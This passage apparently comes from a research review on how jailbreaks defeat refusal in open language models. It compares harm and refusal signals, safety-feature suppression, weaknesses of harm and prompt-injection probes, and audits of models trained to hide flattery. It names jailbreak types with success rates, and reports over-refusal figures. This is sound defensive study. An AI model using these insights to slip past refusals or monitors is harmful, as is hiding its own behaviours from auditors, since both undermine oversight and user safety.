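*HARC* measured both signals for three types of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. It took each reading at layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. It also read the activations during the first 32 tokens of the reply, using new directions computed from harmful, harmless and refused replies.

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
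|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona | high | low | high |
| Repeated rewriting | low | high | high |
| Disguising the request as code | low | low | moderate |

The same visible failure therefore came with three different internal patterns. The last column shows that a model can miss the harm in a request and then represent it while writing the answer. The researchers took each reply reading at the token where the signal peaked for that type of prompt, so the harm signal was strong at some point in the reply but may not have been strong throughout.

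The result for rewriting is puzzling because a model with a high refusal signal should refuse. The signal may be too weak or appear too late to cause a refusal, or the model may begin with a refusal and then answer, as with some jailbreaks in the LOCA study. The low harm signal is also uncertain, because rewriting a prompt can change its last token.

### Training the two signals to rise together

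HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a training method based on these patterns. It trains a model to produce both signals whenever a request is harmful, so that an attack has to suppress both to succeed. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the training loss is

$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here p is the cosine similarity between an activation and the relevant direction, and m is the level that both similarities should reach. Suppose m is 0.3 and a prompt has a harm signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of −0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive value of either signal. The method applies the same rule to activations during the reply, so the model may still detect harm that it missed in the prompt.

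The results for Llama 3.1 8B show what this adds to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Measure (%) | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of repeated rewriting | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Success of persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Success of nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Success of code disguise | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |

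HARC's clearest advantage is that it reduces jailbreaks without increasing over-refusal on XSTest. Its success against rewriting is poor evidence for the internal diagnosis, because ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. Coupling the signals only in the prompt or only in the reply stopped about as many attacks overall as coupling them in both, but the combined version had lower over-refusal.

Code disguise improved least, which fits the finding that neither signal was present in those prompts. The researchers explain this by saying that activations nearly perpendicular to both directions give the training almost no gradient to work with. The mathematics does not support that. If θ is the angle between an activation h and a direction, the gradient of their cosine similarity with respect to h has size

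$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}$$

For a given size of h, this is largest when the two are perpendicular. A likelier explanation is that the training data, which consisted of harmful requests from an existing safety dataset, included few or no requests disguised as code. Another training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, cut the success rate of requests disguised as code to 15.7%, but the resulting model refused 48.8% of the safe XSTest prompts.

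### How harm features affect refusal features

The readings so far show that the two signals can diverge, but not whether one causes the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched near the refusal direction for the features that contributed most to refusal in each of seven harm categories. They labelled the features that appeared in every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

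They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing much larger random sets of features lowered them by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual opening of a refusal, also fell much more than it did with random features. Refusal features therefore depend partly on harm features, although the negative values used in the test lie outside the features' normal range.

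The labels depend on how many categories share a feature, not on what it represents, so a feature that represents harm in general would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature.

Yeo and colleagues next compared jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests, using only pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The table gives the fall in activation from the plain version to the jailbreak:

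| Model and outcome | Refusal features (%) | Harm features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73 | 49 |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40 | 10 |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10 | 5 |

Successful jailbreaks reduced refusal features more than harm features in both Llama and Gemma. In Llama, the harm features barely changed, which is consistent with the model representing the request as harmful but still answering it. In Gemma, both harm and refusal features fell substantially. The prompts came from the same collection, so the internal cause can depend on the model as well as the attack.

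A rough calculation suggests that these jailbreaks probably weakened refusal features mostly by some route other than the harm features. Multiplying a harm feature's activation by −3 lowers it by four times its original value, and in Llama this cut refusal features by 51%. If the effect were proportional, a 10% fall in harm features would cut refusal features by only about 1.3%, compared with the 40% observed. In Gemma, the same calculation gives about 6%, compared with 73%. The effect may not be proportional, and the two experiments used somewhat different sets of harm features, but the gaps are large.

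### Why the internal studies disagree

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, concluded that jailbreaks work by making the model represent harmful prompts as safe. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe versions of the same prompts, then applied the probes to seven types of jailbreak in five models. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. JBShield, a defence against jailbreaks, is instead based on the finding that the model still detects the harm but another signal overrides it.

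The early-layer readings are weak evidence of deception because the probes in Llama 2 7B became highly accurate only from about the tenth layer. Before that, they were less reliable even on plain harmful requests. In roughly the last ten layers, the probes still classified jailbreaks that used code disguise or nested fiction as safe, but they classified those that used repeated rewriting as harmful.

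Token position may explain much of the remaining disagreement. He and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The probes' training data, like that of the original refusal direction, did not separate harm from refusal. When He and colleagues converted the probes' directions into words, two of the three probe types gave "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. The published version of the study, *JailbreakScope*, defines perception of harm as the ability to separate harmful inputs from safe ones, which a refusal signal can also do.

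Setting these late-layer results beside HARC's makes the pattern clearer:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in *HARC* | Refusal signal in *HARC* | Probe reading by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or nested fiction | high | low | safe |
| Repeated rewriting | low | high | harmful |
| Code disguise | low | low | safe |

The studies agree about all three types if the probes detect refusal, but disagree about the first two if the probes detect harm. The comparison is small, and the models differed. Only the rewriting method was the same in both studies, and the other rows pair similar attacks.

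In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in later layers, so researchers who examine only the middle layers could mistake one signal for the other.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that some types of jailbreak lowered the harm signal more than others. But a steering vector computed from one type could weaken others with quite different wording, so attacks that affect the harm signal differently may still share a later step.

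Neither the claim that jailbreaks hide harm nor the claim that they override it fits all of this evidence. A fair test would run the same successful jailbreaks on one model and read activations at both token positions in every layer.

### Safety features held down by others

A list of the features active during a jailbreak can also mislead, because it may omit a feature that should have prevented the answer. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a feature to be inactive. The input may not contain what the feature responds to, or other features may hold it below its threshold. Suppose a feature needs an input of 5 to activate. It will be inactive if it receives 0, but also if the request contributes 8 and other features contribute −6, for a total of 2. Removing the suppression would activate the feature only in the second case.

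Swain and Dutta studied transcoder features in five small open models. They selected 50 candidates per model that were more active on refused harmful requests than on benign ones, then switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off. Switching off the most influential feature changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

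To find features that a jailbreak might suppress, they combined three measures:

$$\text{CAP}(f)=z_{\alpha}(f)\,z_{\gamma}(f)\,SC(f)$$

CAP stands for Counterfactual Activation Potential. The first term measures how strongly activations point along the feature's input direction, and the second measures how strongly active features suppress that feature. Both terms are relative to the average feature, so they can be negative. The third term is the share of refusals that become harmful answers when the feature is switched off.

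The score has two weaknesses. If the first two terms are both −2, their product is +4, the same as if both were +2, so a high score does not guarantee that a feature is either strongly driven or strongly suppressed. The first term also uses activations that already include the effects of suppression, so it does not measure what the feature would receive without suppression.

The comparison of matched prompts is more direct. Swain and Dutta rewrote refused requests until three chat models answered them, then measured ten safety features in each model. Of the 30 features, 20 became less active, and suppression increased in 19 of those 20. In Qwen3 8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 as suppression rose to 3.3 times its original strength.

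These features weakened but stayed active, so comparing a jailbreak with its plain version could reveal the change even without a measure of suppression. Looking only at the most active features in the jailbreak could miss it. This may partly explain why deleting the most active new features failed to restore refusal in the study by Wagle and colleagues.

To test whether suppression can cause compliance, Swain and Dutta increased the activity of the suppressing features while leaving the prompt unchanged:

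| Change | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features multiplied by 8 | −6% | 5% |

The suppressors also affect many other features, so the safety feature may not account for the whole effect. Reversing the change was much less effective, as restoring one safety feature or weakening its suppressors rarely made the model refuse a jailbreak. A developer could therefore identify a real cause of a failure and still be unable to fix it by changing that feature alone.

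### Refusal that no longer depends on harm

High refusal rates can hide internal failures too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes. They sent each request once in ordinary text and once with some letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet. They put the second version in a template that identified the encoding. The harm gap is their term for the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and benign requests.

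| Model | Ordinary text: harmful / benign refused (%) | Encoded: harmful / benign refused (%) | Harm gap: ordinary / encoded (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 99 / 99 | 82 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 91 / 30 | 81 / 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 93 / 48 | 79 / 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 91 / 63 | 37 / 28 |

When requests were encoded, Llama refused almost everything, while Qwen still answered most benign requests. A test that used only harmful requests would rate Llama as slightly safer than Qwen. The models could generally decode the text, so inability to read it does not explain the results.

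However, the study's automatic judge also counted replies as refusals if they only repeated the request or were irrelevant. Two other language models classified 63% and 49% of the judged refusals as such replies. Excluding the repeated requests barely changed the harm gap for this encoding, but not every judged refusal was necessarily explicit.

Changing the prompt revealed part of the cause. When the researchers put ordinary text inside the template, Llama's refusal rate for benign requests rose from 10% to 83%, so the template caused most of its failure. For Qwen, the template had almost no effect, and the altered letters caused the failure. This experiment needs only the model's text inputs and outputs, but it cannot show whether the model still represented the difference between harmful and benign requests.

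Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to answer that question with a probe trained on activations from the ordinary requests. When they applied it to the encoded requests, it separated harmful from benign ones almost perfectly in all four models. But these were encoded versions of the training requests, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests. On new requests, its AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below its performance on ordinary text. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654 on this dataset.

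The researchers withdrew the result. The lower scores suggest a damaged representation of harm, but the researchers do not claim this, because they had only 100 requests of each type and had not tested whether the signal affected refusal.

### Why the diagnosis changes the repair

A small example shows why refusal rates cannot settle the question. Suppose that a harm signal h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones, and that the log-odds of refusal in ordinary text are

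$$\ell=4h-2$$

The model refuses harmful requests, with log-odds of +2, and answers benign ones, with log-odds of −2. Encoding could make it refuse both in two ways:

| Effect of encoding | h for harmful / benign | Log-odds for harmful / benign |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops using h and ℓ is always 2 | 1 / 0 | +2 / +2 |
| The model represents both requests as harmful | 1 / 1 | +2 / +2 |

In the first case, the model still encodes that the request is harmful, so the repair is to reconnect that information to refusal. HARC attempts this through training, and Latent Guard does it by reading the harm signal directly. Training on more examples of harmful text would not address the main problem here.

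In the second case, changing how refusal depends on h cannot help, because h has the same value for both requests and any rule that uses only h must treat them alike. The model needs a better representation, which requires training on both harmful and benign encoded requests. Adding only harmful ones could teach it to refuse everything in that format.

General safety training does not necessarily close the gap between ordinary and encoded text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three released checkpoints from successive stages of Tülu 3's training. Between the first and last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in ordinary text and from 20 to 46 points under encoding. The model improved in both conditions, but the shortfall under encoding barely shrank, from 35 to 34 points.

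To help distinguish the two cases, researchers could use an activation intervention to copy the harm signal from the ordinary version of a benign request into its encoded version. In the first case, nothing would change, because the model does not use the signal. In the second, h would fall from 1 to 0 and the model would answer. The test would need new requests and a control that copies an unrelated signal.

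## Probes that respond to wording instead of harm

Much of the evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal comes from probes. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in wording too. To find out whether a probe has learned harm or wording, researchers change one and keep the other the same.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

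In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final-layer activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset from one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes correctly classified 98.8% to 100% of held-out prompts from the same datasets.

Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly, a different set of ordinary instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. The overall range given in the paper's text, 15 to 99 points, omits the smaller drops on Dolly. One probe with 99.4% accuracy on familiar data detected none of the HarmBench requests.

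These results depend on the probe's threshold. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. A probe could score the new harmful requests higher than harmless ones and still miss them all, if both kinds scored lower than the training data.

More varied training data helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two of them, and tested probes on each dataset after training on all the others. The two studies overlap on Llama 3.1 8B:

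| Test set | Correct after training on two datasets, Wang and colleagues (%) | Correct after training on all other datasets, Fomin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 86.0 or 94.2 | 99.6 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 41.7 or 15.2 | 90.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 29.0 or 7.5 | 42.8 |

Even with the larger collection, the probe missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts. Across four models, AUROCs ranged from 0.996 to 0.999 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and testing. They fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when whole datasets were held out of training.

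A probe may respond to wording instead of harm partly because it can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. A classifier could identify the source from Llama's raw activations 89% of the time, and from sparse autoencoder features 97% of the time.

Fomin also measured which features a probe relied on only because of particular datasets. If w is a feature's weight in the full probe and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is

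$$r=\min_i\frac{w^{(-i)}}{w}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3 27B had a retention below 0.5. An explanation listing the top features behind a warning would therefore include many that reflect the makeup of the training data. But removing 14 such features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried similar information. These features may be more a symptom of the poor generalisation than its cause.

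### Removing the harm from a sentence

Wang and colleagues ran several further tests to find out what their probes had learned. They began with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases and uses no activations. On familiar data, its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score high on this test without using anything the language model computes, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, also reached 94% to 98% accuracy.

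Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned versions as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. They concluded that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful datasets.

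However, the cleaning may have left traces of the original meaning. GPT-4o was told to replace the harmful words with ones that sounded or looked similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model might still associate such a phrase with the crime, and rephrasing could remove that association along with the typical sentence pattern.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words in harmless contexts. Yet three of the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when the researchers asked them whether the requests were safe. The probes' failure on AdvBench and HarmBench therefore does not mean that these models lacked the information needed to classify those requests as harmful.

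### Harmful and legitimate requests on one topic

A security researcher analysing a malicious program uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair and kept 450 in four separate sets, with 70 pairs in the main set.

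Schwarz built each probe from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests. The probe took the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens of a request, then projected the result onto the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. The threshold was the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 other harmful requests, which should let the probe detect about 95% of similar requests. Schwarz then applied the probe and threshold to the matched pairs without adjustment:

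| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | Harmful requests detected (of 70) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (altered) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (altered) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

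The probes detected nearly all the harmful requests but blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. In most pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than its partner. An invented example with three pairs shows how a probe can rank requests well and still have no usable threshold:

| Topic | Legitimate request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 2 | 3 |
| Medicines | 5 | 6 |
| Malware | 8 | 9 |

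The harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one in every pair, so pair ranking is perfect. AUROC also counts comparisons between topics. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine total comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold of 2.5 detects all the harmful requests but blocks two of the three legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 blocks no legitimate requests but misses two harmful ones. In this example, topic affects the score more than harm does, so no single threshold can separate the harmful requests from the legitimate ones.

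Schwarz also chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the error rates for harmful and legitimate requests was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the problem was therefore in the scores, not the original threshold.

The two altered models are community versions whose makers had modified their refusal behaviour after training. These changes are unlikely to explain the main result, because the two unaltered Mistral models blocked almost as many legitimate requests as the altered Llama. But Schwarz did not test altered and unaltered versions of the same model, so the study's results don't show the size of their effect.

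Schwarz's criteria for an "entanglement wall", set in advance, required a large fall in AUROC and errors that persisted after the threshold was reset. Three models met all of the criteria. The evidence was mixed for the two Qwen models, one altered and one unaltered, because their confidence intervals extended below the required margins. In the other three sets of pairs, the probes blocked 47% to 100% of legitimate requests.

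On XSTest, the same probes and thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of safe prompts, compared with 40% to 80% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different classifiers, token positions and thresholds, so the low false alarm rate on XSTest is a result for one particular setup. The rate was not low for legitimate requests on harmful topics.

### What text alone can achieve

Schwarz trained two text-only classifiers on the same broad data. They used TF-IDF, which weights each piece of text by how often it occurs in a request and how rare it is elsewhere. One classifier used single words and pairs of words, and the other used sequences of three to five characters. The table compares them with the activation probes on the main set of pairs, except where it names other data:

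| Measure | Words | Characters | Activation probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, broad data | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, matched pairs | 0.535 | 0.567 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | 41 | 49 | 58–65 |
| Harmful requests detected (%) | 72.9 | 78.6 | 94.3–100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked (%) | 65.7 | 80.0 | 68.6–98.6 |
| Average error with new thresholds (%) | 50.0 | 43.6 | 22.9–32.9 |
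| Safe XSTest prompts blocked (%) | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0–1.2 |

The text classifiers nearly matched the probes on the broad data, so high scores there are weak evidence of what a model represents. The character classifier also blocked almost no XSTest prompts, so the probes' similar result is unimpressive too. On the matched pairs, however, the probes clearly outperformed both text classifiers, which were close to chance. The activations therefore supplied some information that simple word statistics from the same 200 training requests did not.

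Other probes trained on the same broad data made the opposite error and missed many harmful requests. Those using logistic regression, a curved decision boundary or a small neural network blocked 0% to 21% of legitimate requests but detected only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

Training the probes on the matched pairs largely solved the problem in the three models that Schwarz tested. AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, with an average error of 4% to 11%. Ensembles of these probes also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets of pairs.

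This recovery shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the requests, but not that the information is about harm, because text classifiers recovered too. After matched training, the AUROC was 0.955 for the word classifier, 0.954 for the character classifier and 0.908 for a classifier based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate text model. Adding predictions from the activations to those from the text gave no clear improvement.

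The pairs evidently still differed in wording, since an automated judge agreed that both requests had the same form in only 72% of cases. Legitimate requests may mention permission or analysis more often, and either kind of classifier could learn this difference.

Schwarz got the best result without matched training by using a separate collection of 4,082 requests, in 43 harmful and harmless categories, to build probes that account for how activations normally vary. With thresholds from the same collection, the probes detected 87% to 97% of harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of legitimate ones. They detected only 56% to 91% of harmful requests in the other sets. These probes also used a different prompt format and averaged activations across tokens, so the larger collection may not fully explain the improvement.

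### Harm readings that follow refusal

A probe can also respond to refusal instead of harm, because models refuse most harmful requests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) examined 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 open models. The methods included Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues that uses activations at the end of an instruction.

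To separate harm from refusal, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on those prompts, and define π_BA in the same way for B. They then calculated

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

If both models' probes give identical scores, and those scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, they must predict B's with an AUROC of 0.3, because B answered every prompt that A refused. The result is then zero. If instead each model's scores predict its own refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, the result is 0.4, which means the scores follow each model's individual decisions.

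The researchers tested this on 2,248 reworded requests. Some were harmful but used slang or a persuasive justification, and others were harmless but used alarming words or a jailbreak-style frame. At the end of the instruction, all the readings had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15, so they were largely independent of refusal. At the end of the chat template, Latent Guard's method had a Π of 0.42. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal had a Π of 0.49.

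This supports the distinction that Zhao and colleagues drew between the two positions, but the reading at the end of the instruction, which was more independent of refusal, was a poor detector. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals. Refusals caught 32% of harmful requests. Latent Guard caught 23% at the end of the instruction and 44% at the end of the template, where it mostly measured refusal.

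Part of its advantage came from how the researchers counted refusals, which was by searching replies for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers or refusals worded differently.

Stronger probes at the end of the instruction did about as well as text classifiers. With 2,000 training examples of each type, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. Small neural networks scored 0.809 on activations and 0.811 on embeddings. The clearest exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification. The activations contained information about these requests that the embeddings missed, and the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, with an advantage in all 15 models.

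These results also weaken the case for Latent Guard. It beat Llama Guard 3 on successful persuasive jailbreaks in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but on the broader set used by Mishra and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful requests better in every model.

### A test that word lists cannot pass

Matched pairs can still contain clues in their wording. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of detectors that check whether a situation breaks a written rule. Their own probe, built from the difference between average activations, had an AUROC of 0.952 on an existing benchmark. When they removed the rule and rebuilt the probe, it scored 0.955. A rule from an unrelated field gave the same score, so the probe did not depend on the rule.

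This could have been a fault of the benchmark, whose situations often sound like violations whatever the rule. The researchers therefore wrote 200 sets of two rules and two situations, and combined them so that each rule and each situation appeared once with each answer. An invented example has the same structure:

| | Company kept the data for 400 days | Company kept the data for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
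| Delete data within 90 days | violation | compliant |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | compliant | violation |

A score that adds one amount for the rule and another for the situation cannot separate violations from compliant cases here. Suppose the two rules contribute +a and −a, and the two situations contribute +b and −b. The violations score a + b and −a − b, and the compliant cases score a − b and −a + b. Both groups average zero for any a and b, so no threshold separates them. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the rule with the situation in its activations.

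Text classifiers scored exactly 0.500 on this test, and the existing probes scored 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe trained on the new data, a small neural network, reached 0.670. A language model forced to answer in one token scored 0.507. When it could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 on a smaller sample, so the test was solvable even though the fast detectors mostly failed it.

Failure on this test does not show that a harm probe responds only to wording, since judging harm rarely requires comparing two numbers. But the design would suit refusal research. A benchmark could pair each of two actions with each of two contexts, so that neither the action nor the context alone determined whether a request was harmful.

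### Attempts to repair the probes

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets. Their average effects on accuracy for unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. The worst method removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. This raised accuracy on one set of attacks by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, so those directions apparently carried information about attacks as well as datasets.

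David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the classifier the same but added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it. They read the activation at the end of that instruction. On attack datasets absent from training, an instruction that named the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points (on a scale of 100) in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen.

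Calling the classes "A" and "B" without explaining them gave similar gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The meaningful names mattered more at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, where they raised detection in Llama by 20 points while the meaningless names lowered it by 8.

David and Fomin argue that the success of "A" and "B" answers the concern about trigger words, because the gain doesn't require any attack vocabulary in the instruction. But the instruction is the same for every request, so its vocabulary could not have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The requests still contain trigger words, and asking for a classification might make the model represent those words more clearly. David and Fomin built a better detector, but they do not claim that it detects harmfulness. Learning what it does detect would require a test on matched pairs.

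In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) had more success by changing the training data. A prompt injection is text, in a web page or email for example, that tells an AI agent to do something its user did not request. Standard tests of injection probes compare moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same conversation. A classifier using only position in the conversation and text length scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on such tests.

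The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. "Clean twins" were the same moments without the injection, and "look-alikes" had the injection's formatting but a harmless message. The table gives median results across six models:

| Harmless text flagged (%) | Standard probe | With matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins, familiar applications | 80 | 17 |
| Look-alikes, familiar applications | 98 | 11 |
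| Clean twins, new applications | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes, new applications | 94 | 10 |

Most of the improvement came from the new matched examples. Without them, the same classifier still flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the look-alikes in familiar applications. But in new applications, the repaired probe detected only 58% of injections without special formatting, down from 95%. The matched examples also improved a text-only filter, which does not read activations. It flagged 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications, down from 81%.

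*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same weakness in harm probes. It found that ordinary probes flagged players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Its method trains probes to use evidence from a wider stretch of text, which corrected some errors caused by isolated keywords.

### Probes with strong benchmark scores

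Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a neural network on Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety benchmarks. They concluded that safety information is already linearly separable in the model's activations.

The scores support a narrower conclusion because each test used prompts from the same dataset as the training, with no text-only classifier for comparison. The 99% score covers only plainly worded requests, since the researchers left out that benchmark's disguised ones. Their network also had six layers and 12.6 million parameters, so its success does not show that a linear boundary would separate the classes.

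*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) provides better evidence. It found a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models, using 100 examples of each class, and tested it on three harm benchmarks not used in training. Schwarz adapted the probe design from this work. The two results are compatible because a direction can separate harmful requests from ordinary ones across many datasets and still fail to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

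*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes in four models on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share many alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier, so they evidently used more than individual words. Yet they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful. At a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

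### Controls for an internal explanation

A detector can be useful without anyone knowing what it responds to. To support the claim that a model represents harm, a probe should pass three tests:

- On datasets absent from training, it beats text-only classifiers trained on the same examples, including one based on sentence embeddings.
- It separates harmful from legitimate requests when topic and wording cannot reveal the answer, with a threshold chosen on other data.
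- Its scores do not follow the model's own refusals on prompts where models disagree.

None of these studies applied all three tests to the same probe. The linear probe of Mishra and colleagues comes closest. It was largely independent of refusal and beat the embedding classifier on persuasive requests, but it has not been tested on harmful and legitimate requests matched by topic.

To explain a particular refusal or answer, a study must also show that intervening on the activations has more effect than a comparable random intervention. The "Certainly" test by Zhao and colleagues partly meets this standard. *HARC*'s readings for different types of jailbreak could more easily reflect wording, because each type has its own wording as well as its own pattern of harm and refusal signals.

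## Prompting against internal tools at equal query budgets

The natural baseline for a tool that explains behaviour is to question the model and study its answers, just as a text-only classifier is a baseline for a probe. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison, meant to avoid what they call the elicitation confounder. If questioning alone would reveal a behaviour, an auditor who finds it with an internal tool may have succeeded because of the questions that came with the tool.

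Unequal budgets can also favour prompting. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and not to admit them. An AI agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting and 58.0% of the time with the best prompting tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. No tool that read or altered activations did as well. But *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a blog post by one of Pando's creators, objects that one prompting tool had a large budget while the sparse autoencoder covered a fixed set of 50 prompts.

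Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let D be a set of example inputs with the model's answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

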